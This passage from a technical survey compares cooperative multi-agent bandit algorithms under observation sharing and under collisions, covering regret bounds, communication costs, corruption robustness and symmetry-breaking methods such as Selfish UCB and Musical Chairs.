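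In both methods, each agent sends 2K numbers to every neighbour in every round. Agents can send less if the stages are longer. *Asymptotic Optimality for Decentralised Bandits* (Newton, Ganesh and Reeve, 2021) gives a gossip algorithm that works under a communication constraint and still matches the best asymptotic rate possible with full communication.

### Forwarding the observations themselves

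Agents can also pass on the original observations instead of averages. In the protocol from *One More Step Towards Reality* (Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues, 2021), each message records the arm, the reward, the sender and the round. Agents forward each message to their neighbours and discard it after γ steps. With γ = 1, an agent hears only from its direct neighbours.

A sparse network now affects the logarithmic term. Let α be the size of the largest set of agents in which no two are within γ steps of each other. The group's regret is roughly α times the one-agent regret. For the three agents in a line, α is 2 when γ = 1, because A and C never hear from each other, and 1 when γ = 2. For 100 agents in a circle, α falls from 50 at γ = 1 to 9 at γ = 10, and reaches 1 only when messages last long enough to get halfway round. With longer lifetimes, agents have more messages to forward, whereas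 with running consensus an agent sends 2K numbers regardless of the network's size.

Madhushani and colleagues also let each message fail with probability 1 − p. If all agents are direct neighbours and use every message they get, the leading term in their bound is the one-agent regret multiplied by M(1 − p) + p. With M = 100 agents and p = 0.9, that factor is 10.9, compared with 1 when no messages fail. The bound is probably very loose, because an agent that receives nine-tenths of the group's observations should need only about a tenth more pulls than one that receives them all.

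In Madhushani and colleagues' simulations, making links more reliable did not steadily reduce group regret in networks where some agents had many more neighbours than others. Well-connected agents learn quickly and stop exploring. Their poorly connected neighbours then receive little except observations of the best arm, and have to explore the other arms themselves. To address this, the researchers have agents ignore some incoming messages at random, which regulates how fast the well-connected ones learn.

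Landgren and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a star network, where one central agent is linked to four others. The four outer agents did most of the exploring, and the central agent had lower regret than any agent in a fully connected group of five, although the star did poorly as a group.

### Letting one agent explore

A leader scheme takes this imbalance to its limit. *Optimal Algorithms for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Proutiere and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known one, DPE2. The leader keeps a list of arms whose upper confidence bounds exceed the sample mean of its current favourite, since these arms might still be better. It explores them, while the followers always pull the favourite. The leader uses only its own observations. An earlier algorithm for the collision setting, from *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), works on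 the same principle.

Ignoring the data of M − 1 agents loses little, because those agents are pulling the arm that needs the least investigation. The group explores about as much as one agent would, which is the minimum, and Wang and colleagues prove that DPE2 is asymptotically optimal. The expected number of bits the agents send is finite, however long they play.

As a result, the leader's regret grows as 2.8 ln T with the arms of the running example, while the followers have almost none. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, object that in many applications the worst-off agent determines how well the system works. For example, one drone that behaves badly can crash into others in its swarm, even if the swarm performs well on average.

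In Howson and colleagues' QuACK, the leader and its followers all end up with nearly equal regret. The leader runs any single-agent bandit algorithm and keeps a queue of the followers' rewards for each arm. When the algorithm selects an arm, the leader checks that arm's queue. If the queue contains a reward, the leader passes it to the algorithm instead of pulling the arm. If the queue is empty, the leader pulls the arm and tells the followers to do the same. A follower d steps away therefore makes the same choices as the leader, d rounds later.

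The group regret of QuACK is at most the regret of the one-agent algorithm over MT rounds plus a network term, which is three times the sum of the followers' distances from the leader, multiplied by the sum of the gaps. For 100 agents in a circle, the distances add up to 2,500, so the network term is 7,500 times the sum of the gaps, compared with about 98,500 times for DDUCB. However, QuACK depends on a single leader and on fixed routes to it, and its agents send messages in every round.

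### Fair shares and few messages

Yang and colleagues wanted equal shares of regret without constant communication. In their algorithm, DoE-bandit, all agents pull the same arm in each round, rotating through the arms that they have not yet ruled out. (In the collision setting, this schedule would give every agent zero in every round.) The agents decide when to communicate about an arm as follows:

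1. After each exchange, all agents hold the same pooled mean for the arm.
2. As an agent collects new rewards, it estimates the current pooled mean by assuming that the others have received the same new rewards as it has.
3. From time to time, it compares this estimate with the last pooled mean. If they differ by more than a threshold, it collects everyone's totals and broadcasts a new pooled mean.
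4. The threshold shrinks as the number of pulls grows.

Yang and colleagues compare DoE-bandit with earlier algorithms that also achieve the best order of group regret. The table shows only orders of growth and omits the gaps from the regret column. Δ is the smallest gap.

| Algorithm | Largest individual regret | Communication cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPE2 | K ln T | K²M² / Δ² |
| Dec_UCB | (K/M) ln T | MT |
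| UCB-TCOM | (K/M) ln T | KM ln ln T |
| DoE-bandit | (K/M) ln T | KM ln(1/Δ) |

DoE-bandit is the first algorithm to combine optimal individual regret with an amount of communication that does not grow with T. Its advantage over UCB-TCOM is mostly theoretical, however, because ln ln T grows very slowly, from 2.6 at a million rounds to 3.3 at a trillion. With a gap of 0.01, ln(1/Δ) is 4.6, so DoE-bandit's communication bound could well be the larger of the two, depending on constants that the table leaves out.

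The basic version of DoE-bandit assumes that every agent can reach every other without delay, but delays matter in a large network. Earlier bounds on individual regret had the form 𝓡/M + K·D, where 𝓡 is the one-agent regret (the sum of ln T / Δ_k over the worse arms) and D is the diameter of the network (the distance between its two farthest agents). In a circular network, D grows with M, so beyond some point adding agents makes the bound worse.

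Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2024), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, removed the diameter. In the algorithm they analyse, Coop-SE, each agent rotates through its remaining arms and drops an arm when its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. It forwards all rewards to its neighbours, along with news of the arms it has dropped. When an agent hears that another has dropped an arm, it drops the arm too. In any connected network, each agent's regret is at most of order

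𝓡/M + K² + K√(ln T).

With enough agents, the first term becomes negligible, and the rest does not depend on the gaps. A rough calculation with two arms and a very long line of agents shows how this can happen. After τ rounds, an agent has heard from about τ others on each side and received on the order of τ² observations. It needs about ln T / Δ² of them to rule out the worse arm, which takes about √(ln T) / Δ rounds. Each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the loss, so the total loss is about √(ln T), whatever Δ is. The farthest agents do not matter, because the agent has ruled out the worse arm before their messages arrive.

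Barnea and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound of order √(KT/M) + √K. Their upper bound nearly matches the first term, but it is still an open question how the remaining term has to depend on K. In Coop-SE, agents send long messages in every round. A variant with messages of only about ln(MK) bits achieves the same regret bound. Another variant communicates in only about ln T rounds, but its regret bound has an extra factor of ln K on 𝓡/M and an additional term of K ln K ln T.

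### Arms that only some agents can reach

So far every agent could pull every arm. *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (Makridis and Charalambous, 2026) drops this assumption and compares each agent with the best arm available to it. If one agent in the running example cannot use the 0.9 arm, its benchmark is 0.8. The agent earns 0.1 less per round than one on the 0.9 arm, but this doesn't count as regret because no learning could change it.

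Their networks are also directed, so A may be able to send messages to B without receiving any. Ordinary averaging would then give some agents' observations more weight than others'. To prevent this, each agent splits its numbers into equal shares, keeps one and sends one to each recipient, so the network's totals stay exact. The agents also pass around a correction factor that shows how much weight each has accumulated.

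Makridis and Charalambous prove that each agent's regret is logarithmic, but their bound doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows, so it doesn't show that sharing helps. The evidence for that is a simulation with six agents, seven arms and 10,000 rounds, in which total regret was much lower than with six independent UCB learners. Their theorem also needs a small correction. They state it for every value above 1 of an exploration parameter, also called α, but the proof multiplies a failure probability of 2T^(1−α) by a loss of up to T, and the product is bounded only if α is at least 2.

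### Corrupted observations

Sharing spreads bad data as well as good. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, asks whether the damage depends on the type of message. An adversary may alter the observed rewards by a total of Γ over the whole game. Shi's bound on group regret is of order √(KMT) plus an "effective corruption", up to logarithmic factors. The effective corruption depends on what agents send:

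- **Raw samples:** up to M·Γ, because every agent adds the corrupted sample to its own data.
- **Summaries** (each agent's pull counts and reward totals): Γ.
- **Recommendations** (only the name of an arm): Γ.

With 100 agents and Γ = 50, that is 5,000 for raw samples and 50 for the other two. Shi also states a lower bound for raw samples that includes the factor M.

The contrast between raw samples and summaries is hard to accept as it stands. In Shi's model every message reaches every agent. An agent that adds up all the raw samples gets the same totals as the summaries contain, so agents using the same rule would pull the same arms either way. The factor M appears because Shi counts a corrupted sample once per agent when each computes its own average, but only once in total when all agents compute the same average from summaries. Sending raw samples would do more harm if agents mistook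 several copies of one sample for independent evidence.

Another reason to doubt the bound for recommendations is that it includes the pooled rate √(KMT), even though the agents choose arms using only averages of their own data. Agents that learn only from their own data lose on the order of M√(KT) in the worst case.

Shi also considers observations that an agent can pay to verify. If the adversary can alter a constant fraction of all rewards, the agents need some clean data to keep regret sublinear. About K ln(MT) / Δ² verified observations across the group are enough to make regret independent of Γ, if agents send their recommendations with confidence intervals based on verified data.

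Madhushani and colleagues study an adversary that can alter every message by up to ε, with no limit on the total. Their regret bound then includes a term M·T·K·γ·ε, which grows linearly with T and the message lifetime γ. They limit the damage by letting only a few agents explore, chosen so that every other agent is close to one of them.

Relying on a few explorers creates a different weakness. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (2023) examines an attacker who wants the whole group to pull a bad arm. Against DPE2, the attacker only has to alter the rewards the leader observes, because the followers copy the arm the leader considers best.

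## Why the two settings need different regret analyses

Every regret bound in the sharing setting starts by writing group regret as the sum, over the worse arms, of the gap times the number of pulls. To prove a guarantee, it is then enough to show that the agents rarely pull worse arms. This argument fails when agents can collide, because the benchmark changes, the regret from a pull depends on what the other agents do in the same round, and the agents need to learn different facts about the arms than when they only share observations. A rule that works well for one agent can also leave a group with no reward.

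### The benchmarks

For agents that know the means, the best allocation over T rounds has an expected reward of:

- **Sharing setting:** T · M · μ_(1), with all agents on the best arm.
- **Collision setting:** T · (μ_(1) + … + μ_(M)), with one agent on each of the M best arms.

In the running example, the benchmark is 1.8 per round in the sharing setting and 1.7 in the collision setting. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that the sharing benchmark is inappropriate when agents collide because it may require all of them to crowd into one small region, where at most one can earn anything.

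Regret is misleading when one setting's benchmark is used in the other. In the collision setting, two agents that split perfectly over the 0.9 and 0.8 arms would lose 0.1 per round against the sharing benchmark. Their regret would grow in proportion to T, although no pair can do better in that setting. Using the collision benchmark in the sharing setting can hide real losses. There, an agent that stays on the 0.8 arm forever gives up 0.1 per round, but if its partner is on the 0.9 arm, the pair earns 1.7 and has zero regret against the collision benchmark.

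In models where arms can have room for several agents, such as Hu and Pacchiano's, the benchmark depends on each arm's capacity. It is the collision benchmark if every arm has a capacity of one, and the sharing benchmark if every arm has a capacity of M or more.

Individual regret is also harder to define when agents collide. In the sharing setting, the benchmark is T·μ_(1) for every agent. In the collision setting, only one agent at a time can have the best arm, so papers use different benchmarks. Landgren and colleagues give each agent a rank k and compare that agent with T·μ_(k). *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* compares every agent with the average of the M best means and reports the largest individual regret.

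Suppose one agent in the running example always plays the 0.9 arm and the other always plays the 0.8 arm. By the first definition, both have zero regret. By the second, the benchmark is 0.85, so the agent on the 0.8 arm loses 0.05 in every round even though the group loses nothing. The agents can fix this by swapping arms regularly, but they have to swap in the same round. If one of them is a round late, they collide and together lose 1.7 in that round.

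### Where the losses come from

In the sharing setting, the regret formula follows from one subtraction. The agents make M·T pulls in total, so the benchmark T·M·μ_(1) equals μ_(1) times the sum of the pull counts N_k(T). Subtracting the expected reward, which is the sum of μ_k · E[N_k(T)], leaves the sum of Δ_k · E[N_k(T)].

Besson and Kaufmann derive the corresponding formula for the collision setting. Call an arm good if it is one of the M best and bad otherwise. Let C_k(T) be the number of pulls of arm k that end in a collision, counting each agent involved. A slightly shorter derivation than theirs goes as follows:

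1. A pull of arm k has an expected reward of μ_k if the agent is alone there, and zero if it collides. The group's expected reward is therefore the sum over all arms of μ_k · (E[N_k(T)] − E[C_k(T)]).
2. Subtracting this from the benchmark gives three sums: T·μ_k over the good arms, minus μ_k · E[N_k(T)] over all arms, plus μ_k · E[C_k(T)] over all arms.
3. There are M good arms, and the pull counts add up to M·T. Replacing μ_k with μ_k − μ_(M) in the first two sums therefore lowers both by M·T·μ_(M), and their difference stays the same.
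4. Separating the good arms from the bad ones in the second sum gives the result:

R(T) = sum over bad arms of (μ_(M) − μ_k) · E[N_k(T)]
+ sum over good arms of (μ_k − μ_(M)) · (T − E[N_k(T)])
+ sum over all arms of μ_k · E[C_k(T)]

The first line is the cost of pulling bad arms, the second is the cost of missing pulls of good arms, and the third is the cost of collisions. In the running example, μ_(M) is 0.8 and the only bad arm is the 0.3 arm. Two agents can choose among three arms in six different ways, with these losses per round:

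| Arms pulled | Bad pulls | Missed pulls | Collisions | Regret, collision setting | Regret, sharing setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

When the agents choose different arms, the two regrets differ by 0.1, the difference between the benchmarks. When they choose the same arm, their regret in the collision setting is 1.7, whichever arm it is. The best joint choice in the sharing setting is therefore among the worst in the collision setting.

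The cost of missed pulls is negative when both agents pull the 0.9 arm, because the agents then make two pulls of an arm that the benchmark uses once. They gain nothing from this, since both pulls collide. Besson and Kaufmann prove that collisions always outweigh a negative second line. Let L_k(T) be the number of rounds in which exactly one agent pulls arm k. The second and third lines together equal

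sum over good arms of (μ_k − μ_(M)) · (T − E[L_k(T)])
+ sum over all arms of min(μ_k, μ_(M)) · E[C_k(T)],

and neither of these sums can be negative. Regret is therefore never smaller than the cost of the bad pulls.

A proof of logarithmic regret must bound collisions as well as bad pulls. Besson and Kaufmann show that these two bounds are enough, because the regret from missed pulls is at most μ_(1) − μ_(M) times the sum of the number of bad pulls and the number of colliding pulls on good arms. One line of their proof wrongly equates the number of empty good arms with the number of good arms that have a collision plus the number of bad arms in use. If there are three agents and all of them choose the same good arm, two good arms are empty but only one has a collision. The result still holds because it uses the number of colliding agents, which is three in this example.

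In the collision setting, regret can't be calculated from how often each agent pulls each arm. Suppose both agents alternate between the 0.9 and 0.8 arms, so that each agent pulls each arm T/2 times. If they are out of step, they never collide, and the regret is zero. If they are in step, they collide in every round, and the regret is 1.7·T. In the sharing setting, the regret is 0.1·T either way. Single-agent proofs bound pull counts, so they extend easily to the sharing setting but not to the collision setting.

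This is easy to overlook, even in a published paper. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* states that colliding agents collect nothing, but its definition of regret credits each agent with the full mean of its arm even when agents collide. Under that definition, two agents on the 0.9 arm would have a regret of −0.1 per round. The paper's main theorem still holds because its algorithm, DPE, causes collisions in only a finite expected number of rounds.

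### How large the coordination cost is

Regret can also be divided by what the agents are doing when they incur it. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* separates the losses during initialisation, communication and exploration. Its agents have no message channel, so they communicate by colliding on purpose, and every message reduces their reward. In the sharing setting, papers usually count messages or bits separately from regret.

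Chakraborty and colleagues, whose agents choose points in a continuous space, split regret into a coordination part and a learning part. The agents first find the M best cells and settle in different ones, then each searches for the peak of its own cell. If the gap between the M-th best cell and the next is large enough, the learning regret is of order M · T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. On a line, that is M · T^(2/3), or about 10,000 per agent after a million rounds, ignoring constants. The coordination regret grows only as a power of ln T, so it becomes negligible for large T. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same power of T as for a single agent, so collisions do not slow down learning in this problem.

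This is less reassuring when the number of arms is finite and their means are fixed. Learning then adds only about ln T to the regret, and coordination can easily add more. Besson and Kaufmann report that bad pulls were not the main source of regret in either their bounds or their simulations. For the means in the running example, their bounds for one algorithm have leading terms of 3.4 ln T bad pulls and 504 ln T colliding pulls. The second figure is probably very loose, but it shows that bounding collisions is the hard part of the proof.

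### What the agents have to learn

The agents have to find the best arm in the sharing setting, but the set of the M best arms in the collision setting. The order of the arms within that set doesn't affect the group's reward.

Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand proved the matching lower bound in 1987, long before work on collisions between learning agents. They studied a single player who pulls M different arms in each round. As Boursier and Perchet explain, the bound also holds for separate agents, whose problem is harder. For arms that pay 1 or 0, and for large T, the regret of a uniformly good algorithm is at least about

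(sum over bad arms of (μ_(M) − μ_k) / kl(μ_k, μ_(M))) × ln T.

This is the Lai–Robbins bound with μ_(M) in place of μ_(1) and a sum over only the bad arms. The divergence uses μ_(M) because a bad arm would be among the M best if its mean were just above μ_(M). The agents must pull each bad arm often enough to rule this out, but they don't have to compare it with the best arm.

The numerator changes because M − 1 agents can stay on the M − 1 best arms while the remaining agent sometimes leaves the M-th best arm to try a bad one. Each trial then adds only μ_(M) − μ_k to the regret. DPE explores this way and attains the bound without a central controller. Agents without a controller must lose M times as much only if they ignore the information in collisions, although Besson and Kaufmann at first thought this loss was unavoidable.

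Two papers print the bound differently. Boursier and Perchet reverse the arguments of kl, as they do for the Lai–Robbins bound, and Landgren and colleagues measure each gap from the best arm instead of the M-th best. With the means of the running example, these versions give 0.94 ln T and 1.03 ln T, while the correct figure is 0.86 ln T. DPE attains 0.86 ln T, so neither larger figure can be a lower bound.

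The lower bounds for the two settings break down as follows:

| | Sharing setting | Collision setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls of the 0.8 arm needed to rule it out | 22.5 ln T | none, since it is a good arm |
| Pulls of the 0.3 arm needed to rule it out | 0.97 ln T | 1.72 ln T |
| Minimum group regret | 2.83 ln T | 0.86 ln T |

Most of the regret in the sharing setting comes from distinguishing the 0.8 arm from the 0.9 arm. In the collision setting, agents can skip this comparison because they will use both arms anyway. They need to pull the 0.3 arm more often, since it is harder to distinguish from the 0.8 arm than from the 0.9 arm, but their total regret is still much lower.

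The comparison would go the other way if the second arm had a mean of 0.35 instead of 0.8. The minimum regret would then be about 1.2 ln T in the sharing setting and 8.9 ln T in the collision setting. Finding the best arm would be easy, but in the collision setting the players would also have to find the second best, which means distinguishing a mean of 0.35 from one of 0.3.

With as many agents as arms, the agents in the collision setting have nothing to learn. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that they only need to make sure that someone plays every arm. The lower bound is then zero, but the agents still have to coordinate. If three agents choose at random among the arms of the running example, on average they cover all three arms in only two rounds out of nine and earn 0.89 per round, compared with 2.0 for the best allocation. In the sharing setting, three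 agents still have to find the best arm, and the minimum regret is still 2.83 ln T.

### Why better information is not enough

Suppose both agents in the running example know the means exactly, and each pulls the arm with the highest mean. They lose nothing in the sharing setting and 1.7 per round in the collision setting. If they split over the two best arms instead, they lose 0.1 per round in the sharing setting and nothing in the collision setting. More information about the arms cannot help the colliding agents, because they already know the means.

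Agents that are still learning have the same problem. Besson and Kaufmann point out that if each agent pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, they all collide on the best arm most of the time. Sharing observations can make this worse. Two agents that pool all their observations and follow the same deterministic rule pull the same arm in every round, so their total reward is zero. Two agents that learned separately would have different data, so they would sometimes choose different arms by accident.

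Hu and Pacchiano describe a similar failure in Selfish UCB. In their simulation, its regret varied far more from run to run than that of their own algorithm. They explain this by agents that happen to have identical observations at some point. Such agents keep choosing the same arm and may go on colliding indefinitely. (Each arm in this simulation had room for two agents, so it took at least three on one arm to lose any reward.)

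Agents with the same information need a reason to act differently if they are to avoid each other. They can use their own random numbers, but they will keep colliding if they choose afresh in every round. If both agents know the means and each flips a coin between the two good arms, they collide half the time and lose 0.85 per round on average. If they have ranks 1 and 2, one can take the best arm and the other the second-best, and they lose nothing. Ranks can therefore save them up to 1.7 per round here, even though a rank contains no information about the arms. In the sharing setting, agents that know the means gain nothing from having ranks.

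### One estimator under two reward rules

Landgren and colleagues study both settings in the same paper, which allows a direct comparison. In both, the agents estimate the means by consensus with their neighbours and use the same confidence bonus, and only the rule for choosing an arm differs.

In the sharing setting, the agents use coop-UCB2, in which each agent pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. At the start, all agents try the arms in the same order, pulling arm 1 in round 1, arm 2 in round 2 and so on. In the collision setting, they would all receive zero reward for the first K rounds.

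For the collision setting, Landgren and colleagues propose coop-UCB2-selective-learning. Each agent has a rank k, assigned in advance, and tries to settle on the k-th best arm:

1. In the first K rounds, the agent tries every arm once. It starts with arm k, so no two agents are on the same arm.
2. In each later round, it computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for every arm by adding the bonus to the estimated mean or subtracting it.
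3. It selects the k arms with the highest upper bounds.
4. From these, it pulls the arm with the lowest lower bound.

Agent 1 selects a single arm in step 3, so after the first K rounds it behaves exactly as in coop-UCB2. Agent 2 also needs step 4. Suppose its estimates equal the true means, with a bonus of 0.05 for each of the two good arms and 0.6 for the 0.3 arm, which has had few pulls. The upper bounds are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, so agent 2 selects the 0.9 and 0.3 arms. Their lower bounds are 0.85 and −0.3, so it pulls the 0.3 arm and learns more about it. Once that arm's bonus falls below 0.55, agent 2 selects the two good arms and pulls the 0.8 arm, as intended.

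The agents can still collide while they explore. If the bonus of the 0.3 arm were 0.7, its upper bound would be 1.0, the highest of the three, so agent 1 would pull that arm. An agent 2 with the same estimates would also pull it, because the arm would have the lowest lower bound of the two arms selected. The two pulls would give the group two useful observations in the sharing setting, but both agents would get zero reward in the collision setting.

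Landgren and colleagues assume that colliding agents still see the reward they would have received without the collision. The estimator can therefore treat every pull the same way, which makes the two reward rules easier to compare. This assumption favors the agents, because with ordinary collision sensing they would learn nothing about an arm from a round in which they collide. The agents can also communicate over a network without penalty, which most work on collisions does not allow.

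### What the theorem for selective learning guarantees

As before, σ² is the noise level, at most 1/4. For large T, and with the best choice of parameters, coop-UCB2 makes at most about 8σ² ln T / Δ_k² pulls of a worse arm k in the sharing setting. For selective learning, the theorem bounds the number of incorrect pulls of each arm, meaning pulls by any agent other than the one that should settle there. This number is at most about

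B = 8σ² ln T / Δ_min²,

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between any two arms. Both bounds also include terms that depend on the network but not on T. One of these is K + 1 times larger for selective learning.

The smallest gap matters because each agent aims for the arm at a particular place in the ranking. Suppose agent 1 correctly believes that the 0.9 arm is best, while agent 2 believes that the 0.8 arm is best and the 0.9 arm second. Both then pull the 0.9 arm, collide and earn nothing. They have identified the right set of arms but disagree about the order. Agents using selective learning therefore have to learn the order of these arms, which the benchmark doesn't require.

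A wrong choice is also more expensive than in the sharing setting, where it costs one agent the gap between two arms. In the collision setting, an agent that takes another's arm can cost both of them their whole reward. The regret bound therefore multiplies incorrect pulls by full means:

R(T) ≤ (K · μ_(1) + μ_(1) + … + μ_(M)) · B

The same bound covers a milder rule in which colliding agents split the reward.

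In the running example, B is about 200 ln T and the regret bound is about 880 ln T. For coop-UCB2 in the sharing setting, the bound is about 23 ln T. The lower bounds are in the opposite order, at 0.86 ln T for collisions and 2.83 ln T for sharing. Much of the 880 comes from a loose proof, but part of it reflects a real weakness of the method. The agents have to tell a mean of 0.9 from one of 0.8, although the problem only requires them to tell 0.8 from 0.3.

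If the two good arms were equally good, their order would not affect the group's reward, but Δ_min would be zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Landgren and colleagues therefore assume in the collision setting that all the means are different, and note that they could relax this assumption in the sharing setting.

Sharing observations seems to help once the agents have ranks. Landgren and colleagues' bound is smaller by a factor of 4M (eight for two agents) than the bound for an earlier algorithm by Gai and Krishnamachari, in which the agents do not communicate. Both are upper bounds, so the actual benefit could be larger or smaller.

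The simulations don't settle the matter, because all four use coop-UCB2 in the sharing setting. Two of them could not be run with collisions, because the collision model requires at least as many arms as agents. Both have two arms, and one has five agents while the other has 100. In the simulation with 100 agents, Landgren and colleagues linked each pair of agents with a probability between 0.05 and 1, and average regret fell as the number of links rose. It is unclear whether this would also happen with selective learning. Agents with more links have more similar estimates, which helps them agree on the order of the arms but can also lead them to choose the same arm when they explore.

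### What a central controller changes

Landgren and colleagues say the two problems become "almost the same" if a central computer sees every observation and assigns the arms, because no two agents then pull the same arm. This is partly right. A controller can easily prevent collisions, so the third line of the regret decomposition disappears and the second can no longer be negative. This leaves an ordinary learning problem for one player who pulls M arms per round.

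But the benchmarks still differ, and so does what the controller has to learn. In the sharing setting, it should send all the agents to the best arm. A controller that always gave them different arms would lose at least 0.1 per round in the running example, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. Landgren and colleagues' own lower bounds also contradict the remark. Both bounds apply to a central computer, yet they involve different arms and different divergences. The figures of 2.83 ln T and 0.86 ln T already assume perfect coordination.

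DPE strengthens the objection. It attains the controller's lower bound without a controller, provided that the agents can sense collisions. For very large T, the lack of a controller therefore adds nothing to the leading term of the regret. But proving this requires showing that the agents acquire different ranks and that collisions happen in only a finite expected number of rounds. Proofs for the sharing setting need neither step. The loss from collisions also doesn't shrink when the game is short, and it may then exceed the regret from learning about the arms.

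## How agents spread out over the arms without messages

Agents with the same data and the same rule need something else, such as ranks or random numbers, to choose different arms. Computer scientists call this problem symmetry breaking. Agents without a message channel can also treat each collision as a sign that they have not yet spread out.

### Selfish UCB

In Selfish UCB, each agent runs UCB as if it were alone, with no step designed to break the symmetry between agents. An agent treats a collision as an ordinary reward of zero, so it doesn't need to sense collisions or know how many agents there are.

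Besson and Kaufmann explain why this often works. An arm's index under selfish UCB is its ordinary UCB index minus a penalty. The penalty is the fraction of the agent's pulls of that arm that ended in a collision, multiplied by an estimate of the arm's mean. If half of an agent's pulls of the 0.9 arm were collisions, that arm's index drops by about 0.45. If the bonuses are equal, the 0.8 arm then has the higher index, so the agent switches to it. In most of their simulations, selfish UCB had lower average regret than an older method with random ranks (described below), although that method uses more information.

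The averages do not show that a few runs went very badly. With two agents and three arms whose means were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 17 of 1,000 runs had a regret of at least 5,000 after 5,000 rounds. The three other algorithms in the comparison never had a regret above 100. With three agents, 11 of 1,000 runs failed in this way. These agents used KL-UCB indices. With ordinary UCB indices, Besson and Kaufmann counted 325 bad runs in 1,000.

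Two agents and two arms, with means of 0.9 and 0.1, are enough to show how agents get stuck:

1. In round 1, each agent picks an arm at random. With probability 1/2, they pick different arms.
2. In round 2, each agent tries the arm it hasn't pulled yet, so they swap.
3. Suppose the 0.9 arm gives a 1 both times and the 0.1 arm gives a 0 both times. Both agents now have the same record, with one success on the first arm and one failure on the second.
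4. In round 3, both pull the 0.9 arm and collide. Each adds a zero to its record, so the records stay identical, and the agents collide again in the next round, and the next.

The probability of this sequence is 1/2 × 0.9² × 0.9², or about 0.328. Besson and Kaufmann give the same figure and compare it with their 325 bad runs. They attribute it to the problem with three arms, but their formula contains only two means and gives this figure when those means are 0.9 and 0.1.

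The agents could still escape if two arms had exactly equal indices, because each agent would then choose between them at random. Besson and Kaufmann found no such escape in their computations, but they could not prove that it never happens. In their survey, Boursier and Perchet report their later proof that the regret of selfish UCB grows in proportion to T on machines with infinite precision. The question is still open for real computers, which round their numbers.

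The two-arm example shows why numerical precision could matter. Once the agents are stuck, their reward totals stay at 1 for the first arm and 0 for the second. The two indices can then be equal only if ln t can be written with whole numbers, fractions and square roots, which is impossible for any whole number t above 1. With exact arithmetic, the agents therefore collide forever and lose 1.0 per round, so expected regret is at least about 0.328·T. On a computer, rounding might produce a tie where none exists.

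An obvious fix is to have agents act at random after, say, ten collisions in a row. Besson and Kaufmann expect such fixes to work in some cases, but consider them hard to tune and unpromising for theoretical analysis.

### Ranks and rotation

If the agents have ranks before play begins, each can settle on one arm, as in Landgren and colleagues' selective learning, but some agents then always earn more than others. Liu and Zhao make this fairer by having the ranked agents rotate over the M best arms. With two agents, agent 1 aims for the best arm in odd rounds and the second-best in even rounds, and agent 2 does the opposite, so both earn 0.85 on average.

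Each agent has to learn which arm is second-best without help from the others. In odd rounds, agent 1 runs a single-agent algorithm on all the arms. In even rounds, it leaves out the arm it just pulled and runs the same algorithm on the rest. It keeps one copy of the algorithm for the full set of arms and another for each arm it might leave out, so it needs four copies for three arms. With five agents and ten arms, the number rises to 386.

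An agent that is wrong about the best arm leaves out the wrong one in the next round, so mistakes about one rank carry over to the ranks below it. Liu and Zhao prove that the regret is still logarithmic. Agents may use any single-agent algorithm with logarithmic regret, and they may use different ones. For the running example, their bound is about 165 ln T, compared with a lower bound of 0.86 ln T. Nearly all of the 165 comes from telling the 0.9 arm from the 0.8 arm, which agents have to do if they rotate in a fixed order.

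Liu and Zhao also show how to do without the agreement on ranks. Each agent draws a random starting point in the rotation and keeps it for M rounds. If it collides during those rounds, it draws a new one. Agents can join at different times, but they all need to know M.

### Drawing again after a collision

Anandkumar and colleagues use random ranks to settle agents on fixed arms. Each agent holds a rank between 1 and M, sorts the arms by its own UCB indices, and pulls the arm at that rank. It draws a new rank at random after a collision and otherwise keeps the old one.

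If M agents know the means, the expected number of rounds with a collision is at most C(2M − 1, M) − 1, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For two agents that start with the same rank, the bound is 2, which is exact because each new draw separates them with probability 1/2. For three agents, the bound is 9, while the true value is 4.5. For ten agents, the bound is 92,377.

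The method scales badly even without the slack in the bound. Ten agents drawing at once get ten different ranks only about once in 2,756 attempts. An agent that has found a free arm may still lose it, because it must draw again whenever another agent lands on the same arm.

Anandkumar and colleagues prove that regret is logarithmic when the agents also have to learn the means. Their proof allows for a new bout of collisions whenever some agent has the order of the best arms wrong. The order matters here for the same reason as in selective learning.

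### Musical Chairs

*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) introduces an algorithm called Musical Chairs, in which an agent picks arms at random until it pulls one without colliding. The agent then stays on that arm for good, even if others collide with it later.

Suppose all M agents are choosing among the same M arms. The chance that an unseated agent finds a seat in a given round has a simple lower bound:

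1. The other agents can occupy at most M − 1 arms, so at least one arm is free. The agent picks that arm with probability 1/M.
2. Any other unseated agent picks a different arm with probability 1 − 1/M. There are at most M − 1 such agents, so all of them stay away with probability at least (1 − 1/M)^(M−1).
3. This quantity is 0.5 for two agents and 0.387 for ten. It keeps falling as M grows, but never below 1/e, or about 0.368.

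The agent therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(eM) in each round and waits at most eM rounds on average, or about 27 rounds for ten agents.

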